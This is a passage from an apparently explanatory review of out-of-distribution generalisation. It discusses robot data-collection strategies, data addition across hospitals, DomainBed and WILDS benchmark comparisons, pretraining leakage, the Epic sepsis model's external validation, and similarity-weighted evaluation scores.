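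Zha and colleagues compared Top with three other rules. Equal divides the budget evenly among the factors. Re-Mix sets the shares with a method related to Group DRO. Greedy gives the whole budget to the factor with the lowest success rate, which amounts to collecting data where the gap is largest. The table gives the average success rate over five simulated tasks, in per cent.

| Rule | 20 new demonstrations | 100 new demonstrations |
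|---|---|---|
| Factored scaling curves | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| Greedy | 50.8 | 58.5 |
| Equal | 48.1 | 55.4 |
| Re-Mix | 45.0 | 47.2 |

With 100 new demonstrations, the curve-based method scored 8.4 points higher than Greedy on average, but nearly all of that gain came from two tasks, where it scored 17 and 21 points higher. On the other three tasks, the difference ranged from −1.5 to 5.2 points.

The comparison also isn't quite like for like, because the curves led the team to divide the budget between two factors, while Greedy used only one. Zha and colleagues also fitted curves for single factors on three of the tasks. With 100 new demonstrations, these averaged a success rate of 56.0%, compared with 59.0% for Greedy on the same tasks. They attribute this weaker result to the small amount of data behind each curve. The evidence therefore favours using curves for pairs of factors, but it doesn't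 show that ranking single factors by slope is better than ranking them by gap.

On a real robot, the method beat all three baselines on every task, by up to 26 points. The tasks included folding a towel and putting a computer mouse in a drawer. Each model had only 12 to 20 trials, so even a 26-point difference has a margin of error of about 30 points or more, and the consistent lead is better evidence than any one comparison. On the tasks where training started from π0, a large pretrained robot model, demonstrations that varied the scene's appearance helped most, and more variety in the positions of the robot and objects added little.

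The method did worse when Zha and colleagues doubled the initial set to 480 demonstrations for a simulated task of inserting a peg into a hole. With 100 new demonstrations, Top reached 62.3%, All 72.4% and Equal 56.0%. With 500, Top reached 56.5%, All 59.4% and Equal 63.0%. Collecting more data for the most promising pair had probably stopped helping, and the curves couldn't predict results that far ahead. Zha and colleagues suggest collecting smaller batches and retesting the model before choosing the next factors.

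Measuring success on a real robot is slow, so they also tried a substitute that needs only photographs of the target scenes. It measures how closely the model's internal features for these scenes match those for the training scenes. On average, this worked about as well as using real success rates, but the results could depend heavily on how the match was calculated. On one task with 20 new demonstrations, comparing each scene with its single closest match led to 73.5% success, while averaging over the five closest led to 41.7%.

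### Instructions that a model neglects

A robot can also fail because it ignores part of its instructions. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) split instructions into five factors: verb, size, colour, object and location. They fine-tuned six pretrained robot models on demonstrations in which two factors always went together, for example blue with stars and red with cups. Then they told the robot to grasp a blue cup when only a blue star and a red cup were there. Its choice showed whether it had followed the colour (by reaching for the star) or the object (by reaching for the cup).

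They scored each pair of factors by

$$\text{FDR}(f_1, f_2) = \frac{N_1 - N_2}{N_1 + N_2}$$

where N₁ and N₂ count the trials in which the model followed one factor or the other. The score for colour against object was 57.3% in the model π0.5, which means that it followed the colour in about 79% of those trials. Across the six models, colour was the strongest factor, and most models neglected verb and size. Another AI model classified the videos, and it agreed with human judges on 88.7% of a sample.

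Qi and colleagues then recorded demonstrations in a pattern they call V. It holds a neglected factor at one value while the other varies, so the model sees, for example, the same verb with every colour. It also includes combinations along the diagonal of the grid. They compared V with L and with random choice on a real robot, using the same number of demonstrations and the same number of changes between instructions for each. Each task had 16 possible instructions, and the table shows successes in 48 trials.

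| Task and demonstrations | L | Random | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buns, 100 | 11 | 18 | 26 |
| Buns, 200 | 18 | 23 | 31 |
| Pizza, 100 | 17 | 24 | 30 |
| Cups, 100 | 18 | 23 | 32 |

Across all four rows, V's success rate was 16 points higher than random choice's, with a margin of error of about 10 points if the trials are independent. On the bun task, V did better with 100 demonstrations than either alternative with 200. With 100 demonstrations, it also did better than a set that covered all 16 instructions with only about six demonstrations each.

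It is less clear that the diagnosis produced the advantage. None of the alternatives used V's pattern with the wrong factor held constant, so the diagonal may account for much of the gain. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix varies every factor in turn, regardless of which ones the model neglects.

V also performed poorly in simulations where only the verb and the size varied, the two factors that most models neglected. It succeeded in 51% of trials, compared with 68% for random choice. Qi and colleagues suggest that size is hard to learn because it depends on comparing objects, so extra demonstrations are less likely to help. The weakest factor can therefore be one that improves little with more data.

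### When the mix matters more than the amount

New data can make a model worse as well as waste the budget. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays from one hospital, added X-rays from a second hospital to the training data, and tested on both hospitals. They split patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and used the lowest group accuracy as the score. Four collections of X-rays and nine labels gave 108 settings. Adding the second hospital's data lowered the score in 47 of them (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital.

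If the extra data had made no difference, chance variation between training runs would have lowered the score in about half the settings. The 43% therefore shows that the extra data often didn't help, but not that they did harm. The pattern of errors is better evidence of harm. Disease was more common in some collections than in others, so the hospital was a clue to the diagnosis. In 37 of the 47 declines, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the others.

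Suppose 20% of X-rays at hospital A show a disease, but only 2% do at hospital B, and a faint shadow is five times as common in patients with the disease as in those without. A patient with the shadow then has a 56% chance of having the disease at A and a 9% chance at B. A model that can identify the hospital will predict disease from the shadow at A but not at B. This raises average accuracy as long as the rates stay the same, but it misses patients at B who have the shadow and the disease. Compton and colleagues found that networks trained only to predict disease often had internal features that separated hospitals perfectly, even hospitals absent from training.

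They also repeated the comparison with the combined set cut to the size of the original, and the score then fell in 51% of settings. Some of the benefit in the main experiment therefore came from having more X-rays. Adding a hospital nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but seldom with pneumonia. Pneumonia is harder to see, which may make the model rely more on the hospital clue. Discarding X-rays until the disease was equally common in both collections often helped, but not always.

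Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, study a hospital that has used up its own data and can borrow from others to predict deaths in intensive care. Adding cases reduces the effects of chance in training but can make the training data less like the hospital's own patients. As a simple illustration, they treat the distance between the training data and those patients as the average of the sources' distances, weighted by size. Suppose the hospital's own 1,000 cases are at distance 0.1 and another hospital's cases are at distance 0.4. Adding 1,000 of the other hospital's cases raises the distance to 0.25, and adding 3,000 raises it to 0.325. For the distances they consider, this average is an upper limit on the true distance, so the real increase may be smaller. A greater distance also raises a theoretical limit on the error, but not necessarily the error itself.

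In Shen and colleagues' data, a hospital can add data from any of 11 others. That gives 2,047 possible combinations, too many to train a model on each, so they look for a measure of distance between hospitals that a team can calculate from a small sample and that correlates with how well a model trained at one hospital works at another. The team can then add data from the closest hospitals first. This suits a hospital that wants a better model for its own patients, but a developer who wants a model to work at unfamiliar hospitals may need data from the distant ones.

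Research on image models had already pointed to the mix of training data. In 2022, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* tested possible reasons why CLIP did so well on unfamiliar images. It ruled out the size of the training set, the use of captions and the training objective as the main causes, and concluded that the choice of training images mattered most. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) cites further experiments from 2022 in which controlling for the training set was essential when comparing models.

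Mayilvahanan and colleagues later narrowed this conclusion by showing that CLIP did well on sketches largely because its training data contained sketches and other renditions. "More diverse data" is therefore poor guidance for a team that needs a model to recognise sketches, because varied photographs would not make up for a lack of sketches.

### Checking the choice with a pilot

A team can test its choice by collecting a small batch of data from each candidate domain, retraining, and measuring the gain. The test cases should be a random sample of each domain, since cases picked because the model found them hard would give the wrong estimate. The team should also train a control model with the same number of extra cases from the original domains, so it can tell whether an improvement came from the new domain or just from more data.

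Small gains are hard to measure. Suppose 1,000 labels from B raise accuracy there by 1 point, and the old and new models differ in whether they are right on 5% of test cases. With n test cases, the margin of error for the gain is

$$1.96\sqrt{0.05/n}$$

which is 0.8 points for 3,000 cases. A pilot of 100 labels, with an expected gain of about 0.1 points, would tell the team nothing. The margin also leaves out the variation between training runs, so the team should average several runs of each model.

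The decision may not require a precise slope. If A's labels do add 2 points there, B is the better choice as long as its own gain exceeds 0.17 points per 1,000 labels, because 0.6 × 0.17 is about 0.1. A measured gain of 1 point, plus or minus 0.8, is just enough to settle this. If the pilot can't settle it, the team can remove some of B's existing labels and retrain, as Zha and colleagues do with demonstrations. Removing 2,000 labels should have a larger effect than adding 200, and it requires no new labelling. Gains usually shrink as data accumulates, so the result will tend to overstate what the next labels will add.

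Domains used to choose data can't also serve as the final test. A robotics team with ten kitchens could record in six, use two to compare pilot datasets, and leave two untouched until the end. If the final model improves in the comparison kitchens but not in the final pair, the team has probably chosen data that suit only the comparison kitchens. It would then need new test kitchens for the next round, because it has used the final pair to make a decision.

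## What changes when the gap becomes a target or a headline figure

A team can use the gap privately to choose what data to add next. Once OOD results appear on a leaderboard or in a sales document, people start working to improve them, and a better figure may no longer mean a better model. The clearest evidence comes from research on training methods, where researchers use shared OOD tests to judge which methods count as progress. Their headline figure is usually the OOD score averaged over several datasets, rather than the gap. There is much less evidence that a published gap has changed what companies sell or hospitals buy.

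### Specialised methods against ordinary training

Researchers have proposed many training methods meant to beat ordinary training (ERM) on new domains. Two well-known ones add a penalty to the usual loss. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's internal features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features that need a different final classifier in each domain.

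By 2020 the published results were hard to compare, because papers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test with nine methods (including ERM) and seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time, trained on the others, and tried 20 random settings for each method. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

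Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) beat the best earlier result on all four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give a comparison. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, it averaged 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best published method. They suspect that their larger network, careful tuning and random alterations to the training images made the difference. With the same advantages, no specialised method beat ERM's overall average by more than a percentage point. This suggests that some earlier gains came from comparing new methods with a weak version of ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that their result doesn't refute the earlier papers, since better techniques might still lift some competing methods above ERM.

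The ranking also depends on how developers choose among the trained versions of each method. DomainBed compares three rules: choosing the version that does best on held-out cases from the training domains, on a training domain withheld during training, or on the test domain itself. The table gives each method's average OOD accuracy in per cent and its rank among the nine.

| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on a left-out training domain | Chosen on the test domain |
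|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 (3rd) | 63.8 (4th) | 68.9 (6th) |
| CORAL | 67.2 (1st) | 63.9 (3rd) | 69.1 (joint 3rd) |
| MMD | 66.8 (joint 4th) | 64.7 (1st) | 69.4 (1st) |
| IRM | 66.0 (8th) | 62.9 (6th) | 69.2 (2nd) |
| Group DRO | 65.5 (9th) | 61.8 (7th) | 68.4 (8th) |

IRM rises from eighth place to second when the developer can select models using the test domain, but only because of one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST. In this dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit is linked to its label, and the link changes between domains. Selecting on the test domain raised IRM's score on Colored MNIST from 51.8% to 70.2%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged about 1.8 points less than ERM under the same rule. MMD is another method that matches features across domains, and its lead also comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM is slightly ahead of MMD under all three selection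 rules.

As in the frequency example from WOODS, choosing between versions of a model by their performance on the training domains favours versions that rely on the shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone proposing a method also say how to choose its settings. They don't accept results obtained by selecting on the test domain as valid benchmark results, and they allowed each method only 20 evaluations on that domain.

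Koh and colleagues found a similar result on WILDS. They used a separate OOD validation set to select every model, so selection on the training domains can't explain the result. Scores are percentages, except macro F1, which is out of 100.

| Data and score | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour patches, accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
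| Cell images, accuracy | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Molecules, average precision | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Product reviews, 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion, accuracy | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Extra weight on rare groups helped with the online comments. The only other improvement over ERM in the benchmark was CORAL's 1.8 points on the wildlife photographs. Koh and colleagues note that most of these methods were developed for other problems. CORAL's inventors, for example, designed it for cases with unlabelled target data. In 2022, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues found marginal gains over ERM on several of their real-world time-series datasets.

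### Leakage through pretraining and selection

Most networks in these comparisons start from weights trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* how much of the OOD score comes from that earlier training. They compared training the whole network with training only the last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. If the knowledge needed for the test came from the training domains, training the whole network should help.

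Training the whole network instead of only the last layer raised accuracy on PACS sketches from 45.9% to 77.1%. On PACS photographs, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 97.7% to 97.4%. On Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles, it lowered average accuracy from 67.9% to 65.5%. The sketches were also the PACS images least like ImageNet by a standard measure of distance. Yu and colleagues conclude that the score on many test domains mostly reflects pretraining. A method could therefore rank higher on the leaderboard by preserving pretrained features, without learning anything more from the training domains.

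They recommend pretraining on images without labels, or not pretraining at all. With one form of unlabelled pretraining, training only the last layer gave 43.4% on Office-Home and training the whole network gave 57.3%, so training on the new domains helped again. This is weaker evidence of reduced leakage than it seems, because the features learned without labels may just be worse. With them, the score from training only the last layer was nearly 25 points lower than with features learned from labels. The unlabelled pretraining images also come from ImageNet, so some overlap with the test domains remains.

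Yu and colleagues also measured how much a developer gains by choosing settings on the test domain. On four groups of domains, the gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 points. Choosing one group of settings for three test domains together reduced the largest gain to 0.7 points, because the same settings rarely suit all three. These gains are small, but many published differences between methods are no larger.

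A repeat comparison of ten methods used pretraining on unlabelled data and, on the two largest datasets, tested each model on two domains. The table gives each method's average accuracy over five datasets, in per cent, and its rank for two network designs, ResNet-50 and the newer ViT.

| Method | Labelled pretraining, ResNet-50 | Unlabelled pretraining, ResNet-50 | Unlabelled pretraining, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
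| SWAD | 72.9 (1st) | 69.0 (1st) | 73.8 (1st) |
| CORAL | 70.9 (2nd) | 67.8 (3rd) | 71.9 (3rd) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3rd) | 65.4 (8th) | 71.8 (6th) |
| SagNet | 70.2 (4th) | 65.2 (9th) | 71.2 (9th) |
| ERM | 69.6 (6th) | 65.7 (6th) | 71.8 (5th) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7th) | 67.9 (2nd) | 72.0 (2nd) |

Fishr and SagNet, which are designed to find features that stay the same across domains, beat ERM on the old leaderboard but not on the new ones. The ranks exaggerate some of the changes, since only 0.4 points separate second place from seventh with the ViT network. Yu and colleagues also argue that the new rankings agree better with those obtained without pretraining, with rank correlations of about 0.6, compared with 0.26 for the old rankings, but with only ten methods that difference could easily be chance.

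SWAD came first every time, 2.0 to 3.3 points above ERM. It averages a network's weights over many training steps without matching domains, so the most consistent improvement in this comparison came from a general training technique.

### How the choice of shifts affects the result

A benchmark's designers also influence the result by choosing which shifts to include. WILDS included only shifts that caused a large drop in performance, because its purpose is to give researchers problems to work on. Koh and colleagues describe several real shifts that they left out. Many of the shifts they tried in product and business reviews, such as new product categories or later years, caused only modest drops.

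Models trained on data from police stops in New York had to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Their performance differed widely between racial groups and between places. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results didn't improve performance on those groups, so the shift wasn't the cause of the differences. One suggested explanation is that biased policing had made the data noisier for some groups. The protein-binding data did show a gap between cell types, but no model could fit all the cell types at once, even with training data from each.

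The gaps in WILDS therefore can't be used to estimate how common large drops are. Suppose a field has 40 real shifts, of which 10 produce gaps of 20 points and 30 produce gaps of 2. A benchmark made from the first ten has an average gap of 20 points, while the average for the field is 6.5. Koh and colleagues state their selection rule openly, but people can easily leave it out when they quote the gaps as the usual drop from moving a model to a new place.

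Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, object to a different kind of selection. On many popular benchmarks, ERM often does best and OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. They argue this happens because the benchmarks lack the shifts they are supposed to test, in which relying on a spurious correlation hurts accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* explains the problem with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A model may learn to call any animal on grass a cow, and a test in which nearly all the cows are still on grass won't reveal this.

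Suppose one model identifies animals by the background, which gives the right answer for 90% of training photographs, and another uses the animal's shape, which gives the right answer for 75%. In a new region where the background is right 80% of the time, the background model scores 80% and the shape model still scores 75%. The benchmark ranks the background model first, even though its gap is 10 points and the shape model has none. The shape model scores higher only in regions where the background is right less than 75% of the time.

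A large gap isn't enough to make a benchmark suitable for this purpose. The WILDS satellite images have a mixed-to-test gap of 16.3 points, but ID and OOD accuracy have a close linear relationship across models, so the models with the best ID scores still do best OOD. Salaudeen and Chiou's team suggests prioritising datasets where this relationship doesn't hold. The subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues found with OODSelect are one source of such datasets.

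This remedy also introduces a selection effect. Tests chosen because models with better ID accuracy do worse on them can't show how often that happens in use. The argument also doesn't explain every failure of specialised methods. ID and OOD accuracy have no linear relationship in the tumour data, but CORAL and IRM still scored below ERM at the new hospital. If a shortcut keeps working everywhere a buyer will use the model, the benchmark correctly ranks ERM above the specialised methods for that buyer.

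### Specialised methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent work hasn't produced a method that performs best in general. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still describes empirical risk minimisation (ERM) as hard to beat, and cites a 2022 comparison on ten datasets in which adding unlabelled data often failed to improve on a strong ERM baseline.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies on the classifiers of malicious prompts, including reweighting the data and training the classifier to ignore which dataset a prompt came from. The remedies changed the result on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, and none closed the 8.4-point gap. The largest drop came from deleting the part of the activations that identifies the dataset. Fomin found that this part overlaps with the part that identifies malicious prompts, so removing one damages the other. Fomin did not tune the remedies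 exhaustively, and the largest improvement was on a different language model from the one with the 8.4-point gap.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that specialised methods are better suited to datasets such as Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, where the misleading feature is easy to describe and shifts strongly, than to the subtler shifts typical of DomainBed. On a version of Colored MNIST, IRM scored 72.0% and ERM 69.0% with 500 training examples, and 91.0% and 90.0% with 2,000. Judging by the spread over five runs, IRM's leads of 3 points and 1 point have margins of error of about 3 points and 1.3 points, so IRM may not be better at either size.

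*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports much larger gains over ERM for its own method, 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA. The method uses a small amount of unlabelled target data, which DomainBed doesn't allow, and both datasets have a known spurious correlation. Some of the older methods in the same comparison did worse than ERM. The result is promising for a developer who has unlabelled target data and a known spurious correlation, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on the tumour slides.

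DomainBed has changed how researchers report results. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) still compares methods by their average accuracy on PACS and takes its baseline scores from earlier papers. ERM scores 85.5% there. Of the ten older specialised methods from DomainBed listed beside it, only CORAL and SagNet score higher, by 0.7 and 0.8 points. Copying baselines saves computing time but carries any leakage from pretraining into the new comparison.

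### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known published performance drop in a product already in use involves a model that US hospitals used to score patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, the health-record software company Epic Systems, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis.

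The drop of 13 to 20 points partly reflects differences in measurement, so it isn't purely an OOD gap. Epic's definition of sepsis relied on billing codes, while Wong and colleagues also used clinical criteria. The timing of the scores mattered even more. Wong and colleagues counted only the scores the model gave before sepsis began. When they included scores from up to three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. By then, staff may already have ordered tests or antibiotics, and those orders make the patient easier to identify. Much of the apparent drop may therefore come from the timing rule rather than the new hospital. For a hospital that wants an early warning, 0.63 is still the more relevant figure.

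Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In October 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic was revising the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The timing suggests that the outside test and the criticism that followed influenced the product, though other pressure on the company may also have contributed. There is little evidence on how many hospitals changed their practice, or whether patients did better as a result.

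Regulators can also make developers disclose external results. A US health department rule of December 2023 covered predictive tools supplied with certified health-record software. It required developers to report performance on data from the same source as the training data and on data from a different source, though they could state that external results weren't available. The rule set no maximum gap. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements. There is little evidence on whether such disclosures change what hospitals buy.

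### Improving the headline without improving the model

A published gap shows buyers that a score depends on where the developer measured it. A hospital that sees scores of 0.83 and 0.63 side by side can ask what differed between the tests. But a developer who is judged by the gap can reduce it without helping users, for example by lowering the in-distribution score or choosing a more favourable reference score.

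The developer can also choose which test site to report. Suppose a model's true gap is 10 points at each of five hospitals, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The smallest of the five measured gaps will be about 6.5 points on average. A developer who publishes only that one will appear to have reduced the gap by a third. Naming the test hospitals before anyone sees the results would prevent this.

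A leaderboard can also reward choices that aren't possible in use. Yu and colleagues point out that DomainBed lets researchers pick different settings for each test domain, whereas a developer usually has to release one model for all of them. A benchmark's rules can also forbid the sensible remedy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons would start by collecting a small labelled set of them. Researchers aiming for a high score on PACS can't do this, so a method that scores well may be less useful than a few days of labelling.

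These are mostly arguments about what a target could encourage. Leakage from selection can be measured, but that doesn't show that any particular team exploited it on purpose.

### Weighting unfamiliar cases in the main score

Some researchers want to build OOD performance into the main score. In *Our Evaluation Metric Needs an Update to Encourage Generalization* (2020), Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues proposed the WOOD score, which gives more weight to test cases that are less like the training data. In their view, evaluators wouldn't need to find a separate OOD dataset or draw a sharp line between ID and OOD cases, and developers who wanted to top a leaderboard would have to do well on unfamiliar cases.

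The method first measures the similarity in meaning, S, between each test text i and every training text j. It then adds up the similarities for the b training texts most like the test text. In the normalised form given in *Hardness of Samples Need to be Quantified for a Reliable Evaluation System* (2022), the weight p and the score W are

$$p_i = \frac{a}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top } b} S_{ij}}, \qquad W = \frac{\sum_i p_i E_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

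Here, a is a scaling constant and E is the result for one case. Mishra and colleagues also used a simpler version, in which they divided the test into three groups by similarity and added the groups' accuracies with weights of 1, 2 and 3, from most to least similar.

The experiment covered ten models, from simple word counts to large pretrained networks of the time. All were trained on short film reviews by experts, then tested on more of these and on longer reviews by the general public. In the detailed results for one network, BERT-Base, errors became more common as similarity fell, and its confidence in its wrong answers rose. This supports using similarity as a rough guide to difficulty. The experiment only rescored existing models, so the claim that the score would lead developers to build better ones is a prediction.

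The next table shows the effect with two made-up models. The weighted score is the 1–2–3 version divided by 6, so a perfect model scores 100. The last column uses the same weights but counts +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, as the 2022 paper does.

| Model | Most similar third | Middle third | Least similar third | Plain accuracy | Weighted score | Weighted score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
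| J | 95 | 85 | 60 | 80.0 | 74.2 | 48.3 |
| K | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 56.7 |

The difference between the models shows up in both weighted scores but not in plain accuracy. But the size of the drop from plain accuracy can be misleading. A model with 80% accuracy on each third of the cases would score 60 with the penalty, even though it does equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases. The 2022 paper reports WOOD scores well below accuracy, and some of that difference comes from subtracting wrong answers.

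The score can change rankings considerably. In *How Robust are Model Rankings* (2021), nine of ten models changed position when similarity was averaged over the closest 25% of the training set. A small network built on older word representations beat the large pretrained models, which failed on the least similar texts. These failures could reflect a real weakness that accuracy had hidden, or the least similar texts could include more wrong or ambiguous labels, whose effect the weights would magnify. Relabelling a sample of those texts would help distinguish these explanations.

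The result also depends on b, which sets how much of the training set the average covers. When it covers more, the similarities become more alike, so the weights even out and the scores rise. Mishra and colleagues present this control as an advantage because evaluators can make a benchmark as hard as they want. But unless the evaluator fixes b before testing, anyone who wants a particular ranking can try different values to look for it.

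Models trained on different data are also hard to compare, because the weights depend on the training set and would differ for each model on the same test. Using one reference collection for all models would make the scores comparable, but the weights would no longer show how unfamiliar a case is to any one model. Similarity of meaning also misses some changes. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that test cases from the original source may not reproduce the writing style, topics or length of truly new data. They suggest adding other measures of similarity and drawing patterns from other datasets for the same task.

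Publishing the accuracy for each third makes fixed weights unnecessary, because customers can apply their own, as they can with a gap curve. If 60% of a customer's cases fall in the most similar third, 30% in the middle third and 10% in the least similar, model J would be right on 88.5% of them and model K on 82.5%, although the WOOD score ranks K first.
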